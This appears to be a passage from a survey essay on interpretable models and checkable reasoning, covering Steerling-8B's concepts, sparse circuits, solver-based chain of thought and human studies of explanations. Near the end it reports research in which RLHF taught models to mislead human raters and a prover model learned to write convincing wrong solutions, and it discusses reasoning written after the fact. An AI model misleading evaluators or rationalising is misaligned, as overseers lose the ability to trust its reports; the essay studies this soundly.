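Named concepts can't cover everything in a text, so the model has about three times as many unnamed ones, which it learns by itself. After the transformer layers have produced the final vector h, two small networks estimate how active each concept is. The model multiplies each activation by a learned vector for that concept and adds the results, giving a vector k for the named concepts and a vector u for the unnamed ones. The residual ε is whatever remains:

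ε = h − k − u

logit(y) = k · w(y) + u · w(y) + ε · w(y)

In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one logit. Here is how the split might look for "Can you stop the dog from", with invented numbers and only two named concepts.

| Part | "barking" | "crying" |
|---|---|---|
| "Pet care", activation 0.9 | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9 |
| "Requests for help", activation 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 |
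| Unnamed concepts together | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Residual | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Logit | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Because the last stage is linear, the table also predicts the exact effect of setting one concept to zero and leaving everything else alone. Doing this to "pet care" lowers the logit for "barking" by 0.9, as the table predicts.

This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because k, u and ε add up to h by definition. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* says that the design removes the direct path from h to the output, but the residual puts back anything the concepts leave out. If the model recalculated the residual after the edit to "pet care", the residual would grow by the amount that the concept lost, and the logit would still be 3. Anyone could split the final vector of an ordinary model in the same way and get an equally exact sum. Steerling-8B differs in its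 training, which pushes the residual towards zero and randomly switches off part of it so that the model learns to predict with the concepts, though how well this worked has to be measured.

#### What passes through the residual

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of a logit by the size of each part:

share = ( |k · w| + |u · w| ) / ( |k · w| + |u · w| + |ε · w| )

For "barking" in the table, this share is 2.6 / 3.0, or 87 per cent. Steerling-8B's average rose from 85.1 per cent after its main training to 87.6 per cent after a further stage and 89.3 per cent after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The residual's share therefore fell from about 15 to 11 per cent.

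The measure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so a model could score 89 per cent with nearly all of that coming from unnamed concepts, and a reader would learn very little from the named ones. A small residual can also determine which word the model favours. In the table, the residual makes up 13 per cent of the logit for "barking" but all of that word's lead over "crying", because every concept supports the two words equally. A user can discover this by subtracting one column from the other, but the average share doesn't show how often it happens. When the researchers tried leaving the residual out, the model lost so much capability that they kept it, which suggests that the residual carries important information.

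The split also covers only the last step of the computation. It can show that "pet care" added 0.9 to a logit, but not how the layers below activated "pet care" at 0.9.

#### How people rated the labels

For each concept, the researchers listed the words that are unusually common in the passages labelled with it. Nine people saw the lists for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. In 55 per cent of their responses, they judged that the words clearly formed a recognisable concept, and in 17 per cent, that the words were incoherent.

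Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. On a five-point scale, the names in the library averaged 3.98 and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less, so the raters weren't approving every name.

This is decent evidence that the library's names suit the labelled passages, though it covers only 34 concepts, about a thousandth of the library. It isn't evidence about the variables inside Steerling-8B. For those, a language model rated how well each sampled concept's name matched the tokens that its vector makes most likely, and the ratings averaged 3.81 out of 5 for the instruction-tuned model. Neither test would detect leakage. Madsen and colleagues penalise overlap between the named and unnamed parts, but a named concept can still carry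 information that its name doesn't describe. Early in training, they also often replaced the model's estimates with the correct labels, which discourages leakage, but they phased this out before training ended.

#### Blanks in the input

Steerling-8B was trained on text with some tokens blanked out, so blanks are a normal input for it. Its highlighting, however, uses Integrated Gradients, which follows a line from the vector for a blank to the vector for the actual word, instead of blanking out tokens. Madsen and colleagues describe this line as a path through states that occurred in training, but training included only its two ends, not intermediate vectors such as one halfway between a blank and "dog".

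Integrated Gradients scores can also differ from the effect of removing a word. In the "not bad" example, "bad" received a score of −0.5, although removing it lowered the output by 2. The highlighting may therefore fail a removal test even on a model trained with masks.

The model can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output. Madsen and colleagues say plainly that this shows similarity and not influence.

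#### The cost in capability

To measure how much the concepts reduced performance, the researchers trained small models with and without them, varying the computing power used for training by a factor of a thousand. They report that adding concepts shifted the relation between computing power and performance by a small, fixed amount, and that more computing power improved all four of their interpretability measures. They used the small models to forecast a prediction error of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, close to the actual 2.72.

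The results suggest that the extra error from using concepts didn't grow quickly over this range, but they are a less reliable guide to much larger models. For ordinary models that predict the next token, the fitted curve levels off at an error of 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them, which would mean that concepts eventually make a model better at predicting text. More likely, the improvement with size looks too steep because the concept stage made up about 89 per cent of the smallest models, which handicapped them.

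On benchmarks, Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average for open models of similar size trained with roughly 2 to 16 times more computation. The comparison looks worse for Steerling-8B after instruction tuning. The two columns below use different sets of benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Base version, average score | Instruction-tuned version, average score |
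|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The tuned Steerling-8B scored 26 per cent below the mean of the other five. The concepts may not be the cause, since companies tune their models in different ways and on different data, but the 10 per cent figure applies only to the base version.

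#### Do the concepts cause the output?

All of these results come from the developer, and nobody else seems to have published a thorough test of the model. A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, raises the concern that rewarding a model for matching labels during training could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

The best evidence against this would be to show that changing a concept changes the text as its name implies. When Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector to the model's activations at the end of the main training, about a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strong the addition. They then trained the model to respond to such additions, rewarding it for activating the added concept and for writing words typical of it. Afterwards, a language model's ratings of how strongly the concept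 appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. This training makes the concepts more useful for controlling the text, but a model that responds to an added concept, such as "pet care", may not rely on that concept when it predicts text without the addition.

Outsiders could learn more from two experiments that would take fairly little work. In the first, they would reduce a named concept while holding the residual fixed, and check whether the model's choice of words changes more than it does for a random vector of the same size. In the second, they would test for leakage by comparing the activation of "sports" in pairs of articles that differ only in whether the players are men or women.

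### Networks with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted their models' connections, rather than giving the models concepts, in the hope that a person could trace the computation itself. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every update, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

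They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task well with every other part of the model frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the circuit badly damaged performance, which showed that the model needed it.

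The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One early neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. That value determines which mark the model writes.

A circuit for closing lists provides stronger evidence, because it predicted mistakes the researchers hadn't yet seen. The model has to write "]" after a simple list and "]]" after a list inside another list. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds the threshold for "]]". Suppose the threshold is 0.15. One open bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.10 and two give 0.20, so the model is right both times. In a nested list of 40 tokens, two open brackets give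 only 0.05, so the model would wrongly write "]". Gao and colleagues found that the full model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. They could also make the model write "]]" after a simple list by putting unmatched brackets in a comment beforehand.

Few explanations of language models have passed a test like this one. The circuit is part of the model's own computation, and it correctly predicted behaviour on inputs that were not used to find it. Validity is less certain, because the model was not trained with parts frozen, and Gao and colleagues accept that freezing is an imperfect test. Coverage is very small, since they interpreted only three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Some parts of these circuits also do other things elsewhere in the training data, so a description that fits what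 a part does in the task may not fit everything it does.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single connections. It reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of the same ability, a far larger increase than Steerling-8B's. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For a model of fixed size, removing more connections made the circuits simpler and the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of connections had simpler circuits and made better predictions, but the researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

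They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. Like the replacement model behind an attribution graph, a sparse model used this way may work differently from the original, so researchers still have to check each explanation on the original.

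## Reasoning steps that a program or a person can check

A person may be able to check a model's answer even if they can't find out how the model reached it. Suppose a model factors 8,051 as 83 × 97 and gives the explanation that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Anyone can confirm this by hand. The algebra is correct even if the model had memorized the two factors and added the algebra afterwards.

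A valid argument supports its conclusion no matter what produced it, but an explanation of a model's answer has to describe what caused the answer. Even a sound argument may have played no part in causing it. The results from Liu and colleagues also suggested that a correct answer is poor evidence that the written reasoning describes how the model reached it.

Someone who needs the factors of 8,051 can check a model's answer by multiplying, without knowing what caused it. But the cause matters to a rejected job applicant, because a model can give a good argument for hiring candidate B even if it would have chosen A had the candidates' genders been swapped.

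### Letting a program compute the answer

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) divides the work between a language model and a solver, a program that follows fixed rules. The model translates the question into a symbolic form, such as Python code for a mathematics problem, and the solver runs it to get the answer. This method outperformed ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten datasets, which covered four areas, including word problems and planning.

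In this design, the model writes the symbolic chain first, and a solver then runs it to produce the answer. The model therefore can't write out one calculation and take its answer from another. *SymStep* (2026) wrongly describes the method as translating a finished chain of thought.

A pair of equations from *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) shows what remains uncertain. In words, the problem could be: "David is three years older than Peter. Ten years ago, he was twice as old as Peter. How old is David?" With D and P for their present ages, the model should write

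D = P + 3

D − 10 = 2 · (P − 10)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives P − 7 = 2P − 20, so Peter is 13 and David is 16. The solver's arithmetic is certain. But the model produced the equations by predicting tokens, as it does all text, and the solver has no access to the English sentences. The table shows what happens if the model gets one equation wrong.

| Mistake in translation | Equation the model writes | David | Peter |
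|---|---|---|---|
| None | D − 10 = 2 · (P − 10) | 16 | 13 |
| "Ten years ago" becomes "in ten years" | D + 10 = 2 · (P + 10) | −4 | −7 |
| Peter becomes the older one | P = D + 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Only Peter's age goes back ten years | D = 2 · (P − 10) | 26 | 23 |

The solver finds exactly one solution every time. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* suggests adding common-sense rules, such as requiring ages to be positive. That rule would catch the ages of −4 and −7 but miss 4 and 7, even though neither boy would have been born ten years ago. Nothing about 26 and 23 looks wrong. A person could find the mistake only by comparing the equations with the question, which is easy here but much harder with a 40-page contract.

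*Logic-LM* (2023), another early system, promises faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This confuses faithfulness with correctness. If the model writes D = 2 · (P − 10), the answer 26 does come from the equations, so they explain it faithfully even though they misstate the problem. Whether or not the translation is correct, it doesn't show why the model wrote those equations. If the question had included a professor's opinion that David is 26, that opinion might have influenced the translation without leaving any trace in the code.

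### Checking the translation

Many later systems let the model repair its own code. In *SymbolLKG* (2026), a model writes code for Z3, a widely used logic solver, and revises it in response to error messages until it runs. This fixes code that crashes, but all three wrong translations in the table would run the first time. *SymbolLKG* claims that the result amounts to a rigorous formal proof, but the proof covers only the problem as the model translated it.

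Difficult wording probably makes translation from English into logic worse. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) hypothesizes this about an earlier system, LINC, and responds by giving the model eight worked examples that reason from each English sentence to its logical form. The added reasoning may improve the translations, but it is also a chain of thought, and the model may not follow it.

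*CPUNeSy* (2026) addresses the gap more directly. It notes that systems of this kind accept a formal problem once the model has written it, without checking whether the source supports the premises. It therefore checks each proposed statement against the source before the solver can use it as a premise. This comparison still requires interpreting English, so some uncertainty remains. But whether a sentence supports an equation is a smaller question than the original one, and a person can answer it too.

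Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, train models to write a graph of operations, which a program then executes to get the answer. The training rewards a well-formed graph, a correct answer and overlap with a reference graph. Across five benchmarks and four model families, models trained this way were consistently more accurate than models trained on example graphs alone. They also wrote up to five or six times less than models trained to reason in ordinary text, so their reasoning takes less compute to produce and there is less of it to check.

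Senatorov and colleagues also report that their models tend to derive answers from the graphs rather than rationalise. The executed answer depends on the graph by design, but as with ordinary chain of thought, a model could earn the reward for a correct answer by arriving at 16 internally and then writing a graph that produces 16. Rewarding overlap with a reference graph doesn't rule this out, because it teaches the model to write the expected reasoning whether or not the model used it.

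### Testing one step at a time

Other systems leave the model to reason in English and check its steps separately. *VeriCoT* (2025) turns each step into a logical formula and uses Z3 to test whether the formula follows from the premises. The test is to suppose that the step is false:

a step follows if its premises and its negation can't all be true together

For example, the model may write "so Peter is 13". The solver adds "Peter is not 13" to the two correct equations and finds that no pair of ages satisfies all three, so the step follows. If the model had written "so Peter is 14", the solver would add "Peter is not 14" and find that Peter can be 13 with both equations true, so the step would fail.

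Few arguments in ordinary language state everything they rely on, so *VeriCoT* also draws premises from the source text or from common sense. A false premise can make a bad step pass the check. For example, "Anna is a nurse, so she works in a hospital" follows if one adds the false premise that all nurses work in hospitals. But the premise is written down, so a reader can object to it.

When a step fails, either the reasoning or the translation may be wrong. To address this, *SymDiag* (2026) translates each step twice, once directly and once after restating it in stricter language. It checks both versions in Prolog, a logic programming language, and reports which steps failed and why. A step passes if it follows in at least one approved version. This should reduce false alarms from poor translation, but it also gives a bad step two chances to pass.

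*SymDiag* calls a chain of thought "faithful" if all its steps pass. This differs from the sense used so far, because a flawless proof would pass even if the model had followed a professor's note and written the proof afterward.

### Splitting a question into smaller ones

Many questions are hard to put into logic but easy to divide into facts that someone can look up. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model first writes two smaller questions about when each band formed. It answers each in a separate context, without access to the original question, and gets 1996 and 2004. It then receives the original question with these answers and replies yes. For longer problems, it can use earlier answers to write and answer further questions.

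The separate contexts are meant to keep out irrelevant influences. If the user has written that the answer is probably no, the model can't take this into account when it answers "When was the band Paramore formed?"

The researchers compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model writes and answers the smaller questions in a single context. They tested one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, on 300 questions from each of four sets. The table gives averages in per cent and the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

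| Measure | Chain of thought | Smaller questions, one context | Smaller questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Separate contexts made the model depend more on its written steps and less on the user's suggestion, but they also lowered its accuracy. The same model scored 79.7 per cent when it answered from examples without written reasoning, so separate contexts kept only about a third of the accuracy gain from chain of thought.

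The single-context version is harder to judge because it did much better than chain of thought when the researchers inserted mistakes, but was more easily swayed by the user. Radhakrishnan and colleagues averaged their measures and concluded that it was the more faithful of the two. I doubt the average means much, since a user's suggestion and an inserted mistake test different things.

Even with separate contexts, the model lost 9.2 points, probably in part because it saw the original question again when it gave its final answer. It could then ignore any smaller answers that didn't fit the suggestion. Sometimes the smaller answers supported several options, and the model picked one without explaining why. The model could also fail to write smaller questions that made sense alone. Although "1996" is easy to look up, the model's reason for writing it is no clearer than before.

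These results are for a model from 2023, and the researchers were unsure whether further training would remove the trade-off with accuracy. But the basic design, which gives a reader several short claims to check instead of one long argument, doesn't depend on the model.

### Looking for faulty steps inside the model

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to detect incorrect reasoning steps from the computation that produced them. They built an attribution graph for each step of reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and summarised it in a list of numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly they influenced the output and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct, so nobody had to interpret the graphs.

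They tested it on arithmetic, on expressions built from "and", "or" and "not", and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. A program labelled the steps in the first two tasks as correct or faulty. A larger language model labelled the GSM8K steps, and the researchers reviewed many of its labels. Each score below is the percentage chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen faulty step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50.

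| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 37% |
| Logical expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 | 79% |
| School problems | 70.2 | 62.6 | 80% |

On every task, the classifier did better than all the methods it was compared with, including probes trained on the model's raw activations. Its false alarms would still make it very hard to use. Only 0.2 per cent of the steps in the logic task were wrong, so 10,000 steps would contain about 20 errors. To catch 19 of them, a user would also have to check about 7,900 correct steps.

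The classifier also transferred badly between tasks. A version trained only on arithmetic scored 57 on the school problems, and one trained only on the school problems scored 46 on the logical expressions, slightly worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks did about as well as classifiers trained on a single task for arithmetic and the school problems, but did worse on the logical expressions, where it scored 65. These graphs therefore seem to contain no general sign of bad reasoning, so anyone using the method needs labelled examples of the mistakes they hope to catch.

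Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct errors. Asked for 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the 7 inside the brackets, and got 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication, and the graph showed a very active feature associated with multiplying. When the researchers set this feature to zero and reran the step, the model added 14 and 7 first and got the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

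This is good evidence that the feature contributed to that mistake, but two successful corrections don't show how often the approach would work. The researchers analysed a replacement model, as in other work with attribution graphs, and it may make different mistakes from the original. They also say that the method needs too much computation to be a practical checker. It did best on arithmetic, where an ordinary program can find every error with very little computation.

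The classifier predicts only whether a step is right, while the VERITAS detector from Wang and colleagues tries to predict whether the text describes what the model did.

### When a reader only copies the answer

A much easier check would be to give the reasoning to another model and see whether it reaches the same answer. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave four weaker models increasingly long portions of the reasoning written by three stronger ones. When the weaker models had all of the reasoning, they came within half a percentage point of the stronger models' accuracy, on average, on competition mathematics and on general knowledge questions.

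The mathematics results suggest that this was not successful checking, although it looks like it. When the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5 per cent of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the text stated the answer. The models had probably just copied it, and would presumably have copied a wrong answer too. When they could continue the reasoning themselves, 88 per cent of their first correct answers came before the text stated the answer.

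Cheng and colleagues studied how reasoning helps other models, not how to verify it, but their results suggest removing the final answer in any check of this kind so that the second model has to work it out. If the two models then agree, that is evidence only that the text supports the answer, because reasoning can guide another model whether or not it describes how the first one worked.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

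People can also accept an answer without checking it. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that this explains why, in many experiments, people who saw a model's explanations made no better decisions than they or the model would have made alone. In their view, an explanation improves decisions mainly when it lets the person verify the answer.

Following a marked route through a maze is much easier than finding one. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) and found that, on hard mazes, explanations made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so an explanation helps if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. Highlighted words in a film review help much less, because the reader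 still has to read the review to find out whether the verdict is right.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues report a controlled experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on the model's responses, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect responses when the model gave sources or its explanation was inconsistent. The last two findings fit Fok and Weld's argument, since a reader can open a source, and can notice a contradiction without knowing anything about the subject.

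Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that longer explanations increased people's confidence in answers even when the answers were no more accurate. This is worrying for reasoning models, whose thinking text can run to thousands of words. Few people will check all of it, and its length may seem reassuring.

People are also bad at working out from the text which steps a model used. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Mosh Levy, Zohar Elyoseph and Yoav Goldberg altered steps in models' reasoning to find out which ones influenced later steps, then asked people to identify them. People were right 29.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A reader who can follow the argument may therefore still have almost no idea which steps the model depended on.

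There are too few studies like these. Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 explainability papers and found that only 11 per cent included one, although they note that such studies are more common in research on human-computer interaction. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, four had tested their explanations on users, and 15 said they had trouble explaining the results to the intended users.

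### Training models to write solutions that people can check

If explanations help when people can check them, developers could train models to write explanations that are easy to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions became harder to follow, and people with little time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging them.

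Their remedy was a game between a strong model that wrote solutions and a much smaller model, the verifier, that judged them. The strong model had to get the verifier to accept correct solutions in some rounds and wrong ones in others. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds, so that it learned to detect the deceptive ones, and repeated the process. Over the course of training, people became better at judging the correct solutions, even though no person had taken part in the game, but worse at judging the deceptive ones.

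The model trained to be readable gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained purely for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax", and it resembles the accuracy that Radhakrishnan and colleagues lost by using separate contexts. The game also requires problems with known answers, since otherwise nobody could tell which solutions the verifier should reject.

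Rewarding solutions that people approve of can make models better at convincing people without making them better at the tasks. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using programming tasks and questions about long texts. After the training, people accepted wrong answers more often. The deceptive rounds in Kirchner's game are meant to prevent this by repeatedly giving the verifier convincing mistakes to learn from. They also produce a model that is good at writing such mistakes, and a developer would have to keep that model out of use.

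### Questions without agreed steps

All these methods work best for mathematics and logic, partly because a proof stays valid whatever else one learns. If the two equations about David and Peter are true, learning more about the two people can't change the answer. In most practical reasoning, new information can undermine a conclusion even if the premises are still true. A doctor may infer flu from a fever and a cough, and a test result may then make flu unlikely even though the patient still has both symptoms. Someone checking such an argument has to consider what it leaves out as well as whether each step is reasonable, and neither a solver nor a reader can identify what is missing from the text alone.

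Some judgements have no agreed steps to check. Suppose a model must choose between two job applicants, one with more experience and one with better references. It could write a formula that gives experience a weight of 0.6 and references a weight of 0.4, and a solver would add up the scores correctly. But no source supports 0.6 rather than 0.5, and the choice of weight may decide who gets the job. Splitting the question into smaller ones doesn't help either, because "How much should experience count?" is as contestable as the original.

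The employer could fix the weights in advance, much as Leonelli proposes for public offices, but then a person would be making the judgement and the model would only be reading the application forms.
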